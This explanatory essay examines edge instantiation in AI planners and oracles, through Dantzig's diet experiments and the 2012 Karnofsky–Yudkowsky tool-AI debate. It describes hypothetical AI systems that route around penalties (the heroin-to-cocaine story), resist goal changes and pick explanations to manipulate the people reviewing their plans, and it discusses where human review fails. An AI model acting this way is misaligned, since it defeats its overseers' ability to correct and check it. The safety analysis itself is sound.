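# Edge instantiation in the plans and answers of AI oracles and planning tools

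## What edge instantiation is, and why it matters for systems that only answer

Edge instantiation is the tendency for the highest-scoring solution to a stated goal to be an extreme case that the person who stated the goal did not have in mind. The term comes from AI safety, and most writing about it concerns agents, which take actions themselves to pursue a goal. Many other AI systems only return a route, a treatment plan, a design or a proof, and people decide what to do with it. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2012 about whether these systems have the problem too, and how much it matters if they do.

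### Why the top-scoring answer tends to be a strange one

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described edge instantiation for the reference site Arbital, and the text survives in LessWrong's March 2016 wiki entry *Edge instantiation*. It can happen when someone writes down a score that seems to reward the outcome they want, and a program searches for whatever scores highest. On many kinds of problem, the highest-scoring option lies at the far edge of what is possible, and it strikes the person as a very unnatural version of what they wanted, or as something else entirely.

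In one of Yudkowsky's illustrations, borrowed from the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, the owner of a workshop tells a machine to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water. If the score rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, the highest-scoring plan floods the workshop. The owner then changes the score to 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 if it doesn't. The machine still has a reason to overdo the task, because it cannot be certain that the cauldron will fill and stay full. A plan that builds extra machines to keep pouring might raise the chance from 99.9% to 99.99%, which would raise the expected score from 0.999 to 0.9999.

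The problem arises while the search is ranking plans, before anyone carries one out. A program that only printed its top-ranked plan for filling the cauldron would still print the one that causes the flood.

Yudkowsky offered all this as a hypothesis about advanced systems, and wrote that the problem is much less severe for weaker ones. The underlying mechanism is quite general, though. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) described a system that optimizes a function of *n* variables when its objective (the score by which it ranks candidates) depends on only *k* of them. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the solution. For example, a request for the fastest route puts minutes into the objective and leaves out tolls, noise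 and pedestrian safety. A route that saves forty seconds by cutting down a lane past a school then beats one that stays on the main road.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of Russell's point. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, all of which draw on one limited resource, but the score includes only some of them. If the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute the score includes. That would raise the score, so the optimization would not yet have converged.

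Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The feed's total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers find revenue and engagement easier to measure, so the score counts only those two. The numbers below assume that diversity and well-being start at 7 each, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and that no attribute can fall below zero.

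| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score (first two) | Total value (all four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part-way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, while total value rises at first to the best level the constraint allows and then falls below where it began. Anyone who saw only the early results would conclude that the score worked. Similarly, if a planner that only recommends gives good advice with a weak search, that is poor evidence that its advice would still be good with a much stronger search and the same objective.

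Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge limits to their theorem. Ending with the omitted attributes at their floors "may not even be suboptimal", since the floors might be tolerable. Their stronger result, that optimization can leave the person arbitrarily badly off, requires low enough floors and a world where gains in one good thing can't make up indefinitely for losses in another. And if an omitted attribute doesn't compete for resources with anything in the score, the proof gives no reason to expect optimization to raise or lower it.

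*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports a further criticism by Neth, who objected that the model covers only scores that leave out some attributes entirely, when a score could instead include everything people care about, but crudely. Cross and colleagues found that some of these crude scores also lead to disaster. Their plainest example, from another part of the paper, is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People rate the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.0, the last being a collision. A score that matches the first three ratings but gives the collision 1.0 is highest for the collision. A bad score can therefore pass a fairly strict test of accuracy, but the example doesn't show that scores which pass such tests are usually bad. The definition of edge instantiation calls it a "tendency", which requires that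 second claim or something close to it.

### Forbidding the bad answer

When someone forbids one bad solution, a search moves to another, often a close variant of the first. Yudkowsky calls this new solution the nearest unblocked strategy. In his story, the owner tries to prevent the flood by forbidding the machine to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The best plan is then for the machine to build other machines, moving less than 50 kilograms as it does so, and for those machines to flood the workshop.

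Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives a longer example. An AI's goal is human happiness, and its programmers discover that it plans to give people heroin. They add a penalty for heroin, and the AI switches to cocaine. They penalize all the known drugs, and it plans to research a drug that is not on the list. Later versions of the plan include paying people to administer the heroin and running an advertising campaign to make its use voluntary.

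The entry also gives conditions for the pattern. The search must turn up a similar option when one is removed, and the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the similar options. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition because a person can check every square. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied beneath the entry that he doubted anyone would build a system to maximize one thing minus a list of ad hoc penalties, since the approach "looks totally doomed". He may be right about the designers of very general AI, but ordinary planning software routinely maximizes a score subject to a list of constraints.

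In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the broader term perverse instantiation for any case where an AI does what people asked, but in an unforeseen and destructive way. In one of his examples, cited in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 12*, people ask an AI to make them smile and it manipulates their facial muscles. Bostrom argues that a clever system would know what they meant but would do this anyway, because its goal is the smile. Edge instantiation is the narrower case in which the result is perverse because the option that best meets the goal is an extreme one.

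### A route on a map and a car that drives it

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, such as a program that tells a traveler how far away the airport is. A planning tool returns a recommended course of action or a design for people to carry out, such as a map application that draws the fastest route to the airport. An agent acts on its plan, such as a car that computes the same route and then drives it.

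The map and the car can run the same calculation. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, based his distinction between tools and agents on this point in a 2012 exchange with Yudkowsky's institute; *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage. Both kinds of program begin by working out which action would maximize some quantity, given the data they have. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarizes the calculation for a user, including the action's intermediate effects and other actions that score well.

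A planning tool is much like an oracle that people ask only what to do. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), define an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and they found considerable challenges even in this narrow approach. According to *Superintelligence 15*, from the same reading group, an oracle could be a tool without goals, like a calculator, or a goal-directed agent whose only available action is to answer. A goal-directed oracle might manipulate readers by choosing answers for their effect on them. But edge instantiation does not require manipulation, and a planner that candidly reports its top-scoring plan and the score can still fully have the problem.

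Edge instantiation does require selection by results. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish objectives that judge outcomes from objectives that judge the actions themselves, such as training a system to imitate what people do. Ranking routes by arrival time is a small instance of outcome optimization, which means choosing an answer for the results that would follow if someone carried it out. A program that suggested whatever route local drivers usually take would rarely suggest the lane past the school. It would also never find a route that the locals had missed, and Marklund and colleagues see the promise of very capable AI in its ability to do things people do not know how to do. They also concede that most known cases of reward hacking, where a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign, and that designers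 could usually fix the objective afterwards.

### Three questions, and the weight on review

Unlike an agent, a system that only answers can affect the world only through the people who use its answers. If no driver takes the lane past the school, the bad suggestion does no harm. This splits the issue into three questions. Do the answers tend to be extreme? If so, does that matter when people decide whether to act on them? And will people keep making that decision?

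The map may suggest the lane, but the driver decides whether to take it. A driver who lives nearby will ignore the suggestion, while one in a strange city will follow the spoken directions without looking. Ten years later both may own cars that drive themselves, and then neither will be able to ignore the suggestion.

Human review, in which people inspect a plan or answer and can reject it before use, therefore provides most of the protection. A reviewer has only one answer to check, and a bad answer can be obvious even when the bad objective that produced it is very hard to detect. At the railway junction, the number of settings doubles with every additional switch, so nobody could check how the objective scores all of them. But if the program displayed "turn both trains" instead of carrying it out, a signaller would see the collision at once.

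A reviewer may miss what has gone to an extreme because, by Russell's argument, it is something nobody put in the objective, and it may not be on the display either. The map shows minutes and miles, so the reviewer has to think of schoolchildren unprompted. Marklund and colleagues discuss a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. They argue that random behavior by the agent would be fairly harmless, partly because it takes competence even to write a code change that the maintainers will accept. Such review filters out clumsy work, but it is less clear whether it would catch a change that is skillful and wrong.

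Reviewing answers one at a time can also miss their combined effect. If a popular map sends ten thousand drivers down the same lane, each driver reviews only their own route and nobody reviews the total traffic. The lane jams, and the forecast behind the recommendation is no longer true. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) calls this performativity, meaning that the advice changes the situation it was supposed to inform.

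Even in the heroin story, review works for a long time. The programmers see and block each plan before anything happens, and they lose only once the AI is capable enough to prevent further changes to its goals. Yudkowsky allowed that the ending might not be fatal if the system kept checking new plans with its users indefinitely, but added that "you wouldn't want to rely on this". A planning tool is roughly that kind of system, as long as people keep requiring it to check its plans with them.

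Karnofsky argued in 2012 that the danger comes mainly from execution, so a system that shows its options and leaves the choice to a person is much safer than an agent with the same abilities. Yudkowsky argues that the danger is already present in a plan selected by a powerful search, and that a person reading the plan may not be able to see the danger. The same concern appears in a later argument about a list of plans to cure cancer. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern is pessimistic about whether people will keep the final say.

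The ten cases that bear on these questions differ mainly in who does the checking and how much they can see. One person reads a diet that a computer worked out for him, specialists inspect radiotherapy plans, and the whole city of Boston reacts to a school timetable. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker (a verifier) does the first round before people look. Other cases concern language models that people ask for a plan, and coding assistants whose users have let them do more and more of the work. Two of the ten are arguments and one is a pair of proposed designs. The other seven record what the system returned and what people then did with it. These records are unrepresentative, because people rarely write about sensible plans that worked, and extreme answers that no one recognized as extreme aren't recorded as such. The cases can show how a strange answer arises and what catches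 it, but they are a poor guide to how often either happens.

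## The diet problem: how a harmless calculation returned gallons of vinegar

The earliest of the ten cases involves only arithmetic. In the 1940s economists and mathematicians began calculating the cheapest or most filling mix of foods that would keep a person healthy, and they often got mixes that hardly anyone would eat. The method is simple enough to follow by hand, so readers can see exactly where an extreme answer comes from.

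### The cheapest adequate diet

In 1945 the economist George Stigler asked how little a man could spend on food in a year and still get enough calories, protein, calcium, iron and five vitamins. He had prices and nutrient contents for 77 foods, too many to try every combination, and according to Google's *The Stigler Diet Problem*, he knew of no direct way to find the minimum. *Diet Problem*, a student paper by Glazyrin, Kang and Xu from Simon Fraser University, describes how he instead ruled out 62 of the foods for their poor nutrient content and estimated the best amounts of the other 15. His answer was wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans, at $39.93 a year in 1939 prices. The beans came to 285 pounds, more than three-quarters of a pound a day.

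Two years later George Dantzig, a mathematician working for the US Air Force, invented the simplex method, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *George B. Dantzig* (2024). The method finds the exact optimum for problems of this type. In the fall of 1947 Jack Laderman's team at the National Bureau of Standards tried it on Stigler's problem. The work took about 120 man-days on hand-operated desk calculators, as Dantzig told Lustig in the oral history *George Dantzig*. The true minimum was $39.69, 24 cents below Stigler's figure. According to Gass and Harris (2001), in *Stigler's diet problem*, the optimal diet replaced Stigler's evaporated milk with beef liver and kept his other four foods. Stigler's rough elimination had therefore reached almost the same bean-heavy diet as the exact method.

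Nobody meant for people to eat this diet. INFORMS, the professional society for this kind of mathematics, acknowledges in *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000) that people shouldn't follow such diets literally. But the same calculation has been very useful for mixing chicken and cattle feed. Farmers mostly care about cost and nutrition, which the calculation already includes, and have much less reason to worry about variety.

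### Why the best diet sits at a corner

Stigler's question is a linear program, which Dantzig defined for Lustig as "a system of linear inequalities, plus a linear form to be optimized". The variables are the amounts of each food, such as *x*₁ kilograms of flour and *x*₂ kilograms of beans. The constraints are limits on weighted sums of those amounts. If *a*₁ is the protein in a kilogram of flour and *a*₂ the protein in a kilogram of beans, the protein constraint is *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … ≥ 70 grams a day. Other constraints keep every amount at zero or above. The objective is another weighted sum, such as the total cost, and solving the program means finding the amounts that make it as small (or as large) as the constraints allow.

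"Linear" means that doubling the amount of a food doubles its contribution to every sum. The tenth plate of beans counts as much as the first, which doesn't match how people eat.

With two foods, each possible diet is a point on a graph, with flour on the horizontal axis and beans on the vertical. Each constraint allows only the diets on one side of a straight line, so the allowed diets form a region with straight edges. With three foods, the region is a solid with flat faces, which Dantzig pictured as a diamond in *An Interview with George B. Dantzig* (Albers, Reid and Dantzig, 1986). With 77 foods, the region has 77 dimensions and nobody can draw it, but the same reasoning works.

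From any diet in the interior of the region, some direction improves the objective. Because the objective is linear, it keeps improving at the same rate in that direction until a face of the region blocks further movement. If some direction along that face still improves the objective, following it leads to an edge, and then along the edge to a corner. If several diets tie for best, they fill a whole edge or face, and its corners are among the best diets. The simplex method relies on this. It starts at one corner and moves along improving edges until no neighboring corner is better.

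A corner of Stigler's problem can contain at most nine foods. Fixing a single point in 77 dimensions takes 77 binding constraints, meaning constraints that hold exactly. The problem has only nine nutrient constraints, so at least 68 of the binding ones must be those that keep the amount of a food from going below zero. At least 68 foods are therefore absent. In general, a corner solution uses no more foods than there are binding constraints of other kinds, so adding a thousand foods to the list would not raise the maximum of nine.

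### Three invented foods

Suppose a dieter may eat 1,500 calories a day and wants to feel as full as possible. The three available foods each have 100 calories per portion. A portion of husk scores 6 for fullness and has 1 gram of protein, paste scores 4 and has 1 gram, and stew scores 3 and has 8 grams. The dieter adds a limit each time the calculated diet looks wrong.

| Limits in force | Husk | Paste | Stew | Fullness score |
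|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1,500 calories | 15 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Also at least 50 g of protein | 10 | 0 | 5 | 75 |
| Also at most 2 portions of husk | 2 | 8 | 5 | 59 |
| Also at most 2 portions of paste | 2 | 2 | 11 | 53 |

If calories are the only limit, the whole diet is husk, which gives the most fullness per calorie. With one binding limit, the solution contains only one food. Fifteen portions of husk supply 15 grams of protein, 35 short of the minimum. Replacing a portion of husk with a portion of stew adds 7 grams, so five swaps are enough. The diet includes no paste, because paste has no more protein than husk and is less filling.

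The dieter then objects to ten portions of husk and caps it at two, so the program replaces the other eight with paste. Anyone who heard the complaint would have understood that the dieter didn't want to live on one dry food, but the program received only the number 2. Paste is the nearest unblocked strategy, and the program can find it without cunning or any model of the dieter. It comes next because, like husk, it has a high fullness score per calorie. When the dieter caps paste too, the optimum moves to eleven portions of stew, which may or may not be better.

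The score falls with each new limit, because removing options can never improve the best one left. The diets may be getting better for the dieter even as they score worse on the program's only measure.

### Vinegar, bouillon and what followed

Dantzig went through the same steps with real food. In 1952 he left the Pentagon for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and decided to lose weight by linear programming. His wife Anne agreed to cook whatever the computer calculated to be optimal. According to Glazyrin and colleagues, the program chose among more than 500 foods to make him feel as full as possible while meeting at least the recommended nutrient intakes. It measured fullness as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. Adding more food always raises that score, so the program must also have had some upper limit, presumably on calories.

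Late on the first day Anne telephoned to ask what was for supper, and the answer was vinegar and some other things. In some versions of the story the amount is 500 gallons, but Dantzig told Lustig it was "a couple of gallons". The textbook section *Optimized Diet* gives the amount as several liters a day and says only that the story might be true.

A rough calculation favors the smaller amount. Vinegar is about 95 percent water, so a score based on dry weight should have ranked it near the bottom. The most likely explanation is that the food table listed its water content as zero. Vinegar has about 20 calories per 100 grams, so it would then have looked very filling for its calories. A limit of 1,500 calories would have allowed about 7.5 kilograms, or two gallons. Five hundred gallons would contain nearly 400,000 calories, so that answer would require a second mistake or no calorie limit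 at all.

Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food and deleted it from the list. The next day's optimum included 200 bouillon cubes. This time the table may well have been correct. Bouillon cubes are dry, and more than half their weight is salt, which has no calories. The program included recommended intakes only as minimums, so it did not penalize excess salt. Two hundred cubes would contain about 400 grams of salt, several times a fatal dose.

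Anne offered to buy the best bouillon cubes available and told Dantzig to "be prepared to go to the hospital". He planned to start with five cubes a day and work up to a couple of hundred. But five cubes in a cup of hot water tasted like pure brine, so he set the limit at two. After that, he told Lustig, they either removed or capped another food each day, which was easy to do on RAND's computer.

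The later rounds are poorly documented. Dantzig's friend Andrew Vazsonyi drew a cartoon of the episode that shows bran and molasses alongside the vinegar and bouillon, and Glazyrin and colleagues mention a cap on bran. Neither source gives the amounts, and the order after bouillon is uncertain. Bran fits the pattern because it is dry and bulky and has few calories for its weight. According to Glazyrin and colleagues, the program reached a satisfactory diet once the caps were in place, but in Dantzig's own account Anne got tired of the process and put him on a diet herself.

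Dantzig told Lustig that before 1947, military planners chose among possible plans using hundreds of subjective ground rules, such as "Go ask General Arnold which alternative he prefers." He counted replacing those rules with a single objective among his most important contributions. Yet at home he was again adding ground rules, about one a day, and relying on Anne's judgment as the planners had relied on General Arnold's.

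### Broader patches

Capping one food at a time is a slow way to repair a diet, but capping every food at once can also fail. Kun (2017), a Google employee who writes about mathematics, used a program to find a diet for his father, who wanted to meet the official nutrient recommendations on as few calories as possible. The program at first had a requirement for water too, which it met with two liters of red wine a day. The nutrient table had no entry for alcohol. Kun then capped every food at one kilogram a day, reasonably assuming that nobody wants more than that of anything. The next answer contained exactly 1,000 grams of raw alfalfa sprouts, along with 299 grams of white wine, 88 grams of fresh rosemary and 39 grams of curry powder.

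The full result Kun printed matches the counting rule. The diet has ten foods and ten binding constraints. Nine nutrient totals are exactly at a limit (sodium, for instance, is at its 1,500-milligram minimum and vitamin A at its 3,000-microgram maximum), and the tenth constraint is the cap on sprouts.

One of those nine limits is the floor of 1,800 calories, and the program was also minimizing calories. So any 1,800-calorie diet that met the other requirements would have scored as well as the kilo of sprouts. With about 800 foods to choose from, there were almost certainly many such diets, probably including some that a person would enjoy more. The solver returned a corner because such solvers search corners. Some of the strangeness in these diets therefore comes from the search method and would remain even if the objective scored a strange diet and a pleasant one equally. Kun suggests, as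 an exercise for readers, changing the program to offer several different diets that score well.

His father tried some of the computed diets, blended into smoothies or mixed into omelets, but they were so unpleasant that he seems to have given up.

More elaborate constraints do help. Limits on the number of servings are a common repair, and NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem* recommends them to improve the menu. Locks (1980) calculated a least-cost diet from 392 foods on sale in Stillwater, Oklahoma, in January 1976, using standard serving sizes and a ceiling of 90 servings a month. It cost $15.55 a month and contained 20 foods. A second version, with extra constraints for palatability, had more variety. But AMPL's *Diet and Other Input Models*, a chapter from the manual of a modeling language, tightens the limits on a small diet problem and gets a more varied and more expensive diet that is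 still nowhere near acceptable. Where the diets did improve, people had known what the objective left out and added it to the constraints.

### When a glance would not be enough

The vinegar answer did Dantzig no harm, and the bouillon answer led to nothing worse than one cup of brine. The program had no aims concerning him and no way to act, and its extreme answers came from a crude objective and probably a bad line in a table. They were also about as easy to catch as they could be. The person who set the problem read the answers and would have been the one eating the diet. Each answer was a short list of foods, which everyone has a lifetime of experience with, and nothing could happen until someone went shopping.

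Reading over a plan is a much weaker check when its faults don't show in a list of familiar items. An updated study by Saul Gass and Susan Garner Garille, reported by INFORMS, recalculated Stigler's diet with 1998 prices. The optimal diet for a man included flour, oats, milk, peanut butter, bananas, cabbage, and pork and beans. Apart from seven tablespoons of lard a day, it looks like dull but ordinary food. But it exceeded the upper limit for manganese and fell short on copper, carbohydrate and polyunsaturated fat. To find these faults, a reviewer would have to calculate the totals for nutrients that the program had left unconstrained. Faults that can't be seen by reading the plan are also a danger in radiotherapy.

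A plan's length also matters. Dantzig's wartime plans covered hundreds of thousands of kinds of goods, so no one could have gone through a whole plan as Anne did with the supper menu over the telephone.

The person reading the plan may also be someone it wouldn't harm. Dantzig told Albers and colleagues that a model might find the best place for an airport, and then farmers or some other group the modelers had never thought of would object. He thought linear programming had done well in oil refineries partly because one person is usually in charge of a refinery and can act on the result. An official reviewing the airport plan might find nothing wrong with it, because it would leave out the farmers' losses.

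Daily patching can miss an unhealthy diet that looks reasonable. Each new cap removes an answer that someone found absurd, and the patching stops when the answer no longer looks absurd. If the fifth or sixth diet had spread the same salt across a dozen ordinary foods, Anne would probably have cooked it.

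## A planner modelled on Google Maps: the 2012 exchange

At home, Dantzig would read the computer's plan, object to something in it, add a limit and run the program again. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky proposed that people use a far more capable AI in much the same way. Yudkowsky replied in 2012, and they disagreed about the search that produces a plan and about how much protection human approval gives.

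### Karnofsky's program, line by line

Karnofsky was evaluating the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organization, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its aim was a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals would be safe for it to act on. In May 2011 Karnofsky discussed the Institute by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype and thought the Institute's work important. They continued the argument by email for six weeks and published the exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

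Karnofsky wanted to know why a computer that could predict the consequences of different actions shouldn't simply report them. His model was Google Maps, which displays a route and recalculates if the user would rather take a certain road. He imagined using an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people at all kinds of intellectual work, in the same way to get plans of every sort. When Tallinn doubted that this would be safe, Karnofsky sent him a sketch of the code.

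| Line | What the line does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| `utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input())` | Turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes | Setting the objective |
| `foreach action in all_possible_actions` | Takes the possible actions one at a time | Search |
| `action_outcome = prediction_function(action, data)` | Predicts what would happen if someone took the action | Search |
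| `utility = utility_function(action_outcome)` | Scores the predicted outcome | Search |
| `if (utility > leading_utility)` | Keeps the action as the new leader if its score is the highest so far | Search |
| `report(leading_action)` | Displays the winner and its predicted consequences | Display |

The middle four lines search over outcomes. Suppose a user asks for the fastest way to the airport, and the first line turns this into a score of minus one point per minute. The loop predicts 34 minutes for the highway, 31 minutes 40 seconds for the main road and 31 minutes for the lane past the school. The lane scores highest, so the last line draws it on the map. Replacing `report` with a command to drive the car would turn the tool into an agent.

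Karnofsky could answer that the first line prevents this. He defined it as a human-quality function for understanding what the speaker wants, and a person who understood the request would have thought of the children. He was assuming that the program would not take the question literally, which is where edge instantiation starts. But human-quality understanding is far from complete. A friend giving directions may forget the school too, but this usually does no harm because the friend considers only three or four familiar routes. Karnofsky's program would combine a person's grasp of the goal with a search over every possible action. He thought only `prediction_function` had to surpass existing people and computers, and that improvement would strengthen the search without changing the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is a reason to worry about that combination.

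Tallinn came close to this objection when he cited an older essay in which Yudkowsky argued that a wish, taken literally, leaves out most of what the wisher cares about. Karnofsky replied that this was a problem for an AI designed to bring about an outcome, whereas his would only report. Reporting a plan instead of carrying it out removes the direct harm, but the same plan still ranks highest.

### Why he thought it safer than an agent

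None of the six lines gives the program a way to gather data, take over other computers or rewrite itself. It could suggest any of these things, but a person would have to do them. Karnofsky treated the data and the list of actions as fixed. If more data would help, the program could recommend collecting it and show why.

In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he also argued that the program would have no reason to display misleading results, because it has no overall goal that deception would serve. He allowed that a tool might misinterpret a question, score the options badly and rank the wrong one first, which covers edge instantiation. But the user would see an honest account of the plan, even if it was a bad one, along with other high-scoring plans, and could change the question. People could also test a scoring rule this way before giving it to an agent.

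Karnofsky told Tallinn that the program would be "enormously dangerous", because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, and a greedy or malicious user might want to control the world. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user, particularly one willing to let other people impose checks and balances.

Tallinn had two further worries. One was that someone could connect the planner to a trivial "master" program that kept asking for the best next step and carried it out. In his example, the program repeatedly asks which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the connection would probably be easy to build, but he compared it to wiring Google Maps to a car, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

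Tallinn also worried about `prediction_function`, which he came to see as a rug with every potential problem swept under it. He asked what the system would do with a question as hard as a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and what would guarantee that working on it had no harmful side effects. Karnofsky answered that people estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, and that a faster version of the same calculation should be just as safe. Tallinn put the probability of Karnofsky's whole scenario below 10 percent, because so many separate things had to be true.

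Karnofsky (2012) made the argument public in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, read a draft and conceded that the Institute had not addressed the point about tools in clear argumentative writing.

### Yudkowsky's four unexplained parts

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Yudkowsky accepted that a planner of this kind might turn out to be the best design, but complained that Karnofsky had described one in reassuring English without specifying how it would work. He wrote that an instruction to only make suggestions was "just more English". He counted four parts of the program that were "magical", meaning only that no one had said how they worked: understanding the user's goal, modeling the world, finding a plan and explaining it.

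He gave no new argument about the goal beyond the general one that people's wishes are complicated, though he thought the complexity was finite and that people could learn it. He rejected Karnofsky's idea of building the world model by copying the brain's method of prediction onto faster hardware. He argued that people's best predictions and plans don't come from one simple method that a scientist could extract from the brain.

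Yudkowsky spent longer on the planning step. Karnofsky's loop checks every possible action, but even Google Maps can't check every route. Yudkowsky said he would start with A\* search, a standard method that estimates the remaining distance to decide which partial routes to extend first. If that were too slow, he would try a faster variant that guarantees only a route within a known factor of the best. If the factor were 1.2 and the fastest route took 30 minutes, the program could return any route that took up to 36 minutes. The user's route would then depend on the details of the algorithm as well as on the score, as with Kun's kilogram of alfalfa sprouts.

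For harder problems the gap is much wider. Anyone can score a proposed solution to a Rubik's Cube perfectly by counting its moves. Finding a short solution is hard because there is no perfect measure of how far one position is from another. According to Yudkowsky, it took 15 years to prove that at least one position needs 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. People did this by studying the structure of the puzzle rather than thinking harder about individual cubes, then inventing a search that no human brain could carry out and running it on a cluster of computers.

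Yudkowsky concluded that a planner able to beat humanity's results would have to do original computer science and write its own code. Such a planner would look very little like six fixed lines of code. One commenter added that a system that does long research and writes programs for its own experiments seems both more effective and riskier than a chess program with a fixed method. This bears on Karnofsky's main reason for confidence, that a reader could go through the program and find nothing in it that acts.

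A limited search usually won't reach the true maximum, which may spare the user the very worst cases. But the answer will be whichever high-scoring plan is easy for the system to generate, and nobody can predict that plan from the objective alone.

The last part is the explanation. Yudkowsky imagined asking Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, why it recommends a pawn move. The full answer would be a tree of billions of move sequences, each ending in a score. He then imagined a planner that recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Reviewers could not confirm by their own reasoning that the protein would even fold into the predicted shape.

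A laboratory could make the protein and test it, which weakens the protein example, but the tests would show only the effects that researchers thought to check for. They could confirm that the protein folds as predicted and kills tumor cells in a dish, but they would not learn what it does to a patient's heart ten years later unless they already suspected a problem there.

Yudkowsky expected people to respond by requiring plans they could understand. He thought this would create a new problem, because the system might then choose explanations for their effect on the reader. He borrowed an example from the commenter Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, reads in reply that death is certain, and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost.

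### Making the plan readable

Karnofsky replied in the comments with a more formal proposal based on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI weighs every program that could explain its observations and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. A tool version would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. If the policy looked destructive, the developers would change the objective and run the tool again. If it looked safe, people would carry it out by other means. Karnofsky wrote that more automation might be appropriate after enough safe policies, so human review was partly a stage of testing.

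Yudkowsky answered that AIXI was a poor basis for the idea. AIXI scores its own sensory input, so no one could give it a goal about the outside world. Its plan would be a string of raw outputs, and its model of the world could take any form, so there would be no readable plan inside it to print.

He also thought it was hard for a system to describe a plan's effects usefully, because every action has an enormous number of effects and the user wants to hear about those that matter. He described a plan that frees up a great deal of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collection. Unless the system accounts for the value people place on their music, its summary may not mention the loss. If it lists every changed file, the list will be too long for anyone to read. The same gap in the system's model of what people value could therefore produce the bad plan and hide its flaw from the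 reviewer.

Karnofsky thought that ordinary software had solved this problem many times. He wrote that he would not understand Google Maps' internal calculations, but that the map on the screen shows him what he needs to know. Yudkowsky countered with the example of the algorithm that won Netflix's million-dollar prize for predicting film ratings. It blended 107 methods, and he doubted that anyone could say why it recommends a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways of finding out, though neither he nor Yudkowsky had checked.

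Another commenter said the map might be a misleading example because human designers had worked out that a line drawn on a map is a helpful way to show a route. A general planner would have to work out a helpful display for each new kind of answer, and someone would first have to define "helpful".

### What a person's approval adds

If the display is imperfect, the value of the arrangement depends on the person looking at it. Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought a good deal about what is gained, and how much, when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but had not "made too much progress on saying it precisely". This gap weakens both sides. Karnofsky had claimed that showing the plan to a person makes it far safer, without estimating how often the person would catch a bad one. Yudkowsky doubted the claim but had no measure of his own.

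Such an account would need to consider, among other things, how often the planner proposes bad plans. Suppose that one proposal in ten is bad, that a reviewer rejects nine out of ten bad plans and accepts every good one, and that the planner keeps proposing until a plan passes. About 1 percent of the accepted plans will be bad. If the objective is so poor that nine proposals in ten are bad, about 47 percent of the plans accepted by the same reviewer will be bad.

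So approval helps a lot when the planner is already fairly good, and much less when the search reliably finds bad plans. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the reviewer's success rate stays constant. If each rejection adds a constraint and the search moves to the nearest unblocked strategy, later proposals will tend to have faults that the reviewer's objections haven't covered.

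### Objections in the comments

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had answered a different proposal from Karnofsky's. One complained that Karnofsky had pointed to a vast space of possible tools and that Yudkowsky had shown only that a small subset of them would be dangerous. The Rubik's Cube argument applies to a planner that must outdo all of humanity, and Google Maps doesn't need to do that. On this view, Yudkowsky had to show that every interestingly powerful tool is secretly an agent, and he hadn't tried. Someone else asked how the critic knew the subset was small, a fair question because the argument depends on it. Another reader noted that automated theorem provers had already found results that people hadn't, without doing anything like human research.

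A second objection was that decision-support software has no hidden aims. "There are no dark secrets lurking in the soul of A\*", one commenter wrote. They argued that the map might be out of date or the algorithm clumsy, but users could do dry runs until they trusted it, and a program with information only about roads couldn't produce a catastrophe. They accepted that this defense meant limiting such tools to jobs like deciding where products go on a shop's shelves and keeping them away from corporate strategy.

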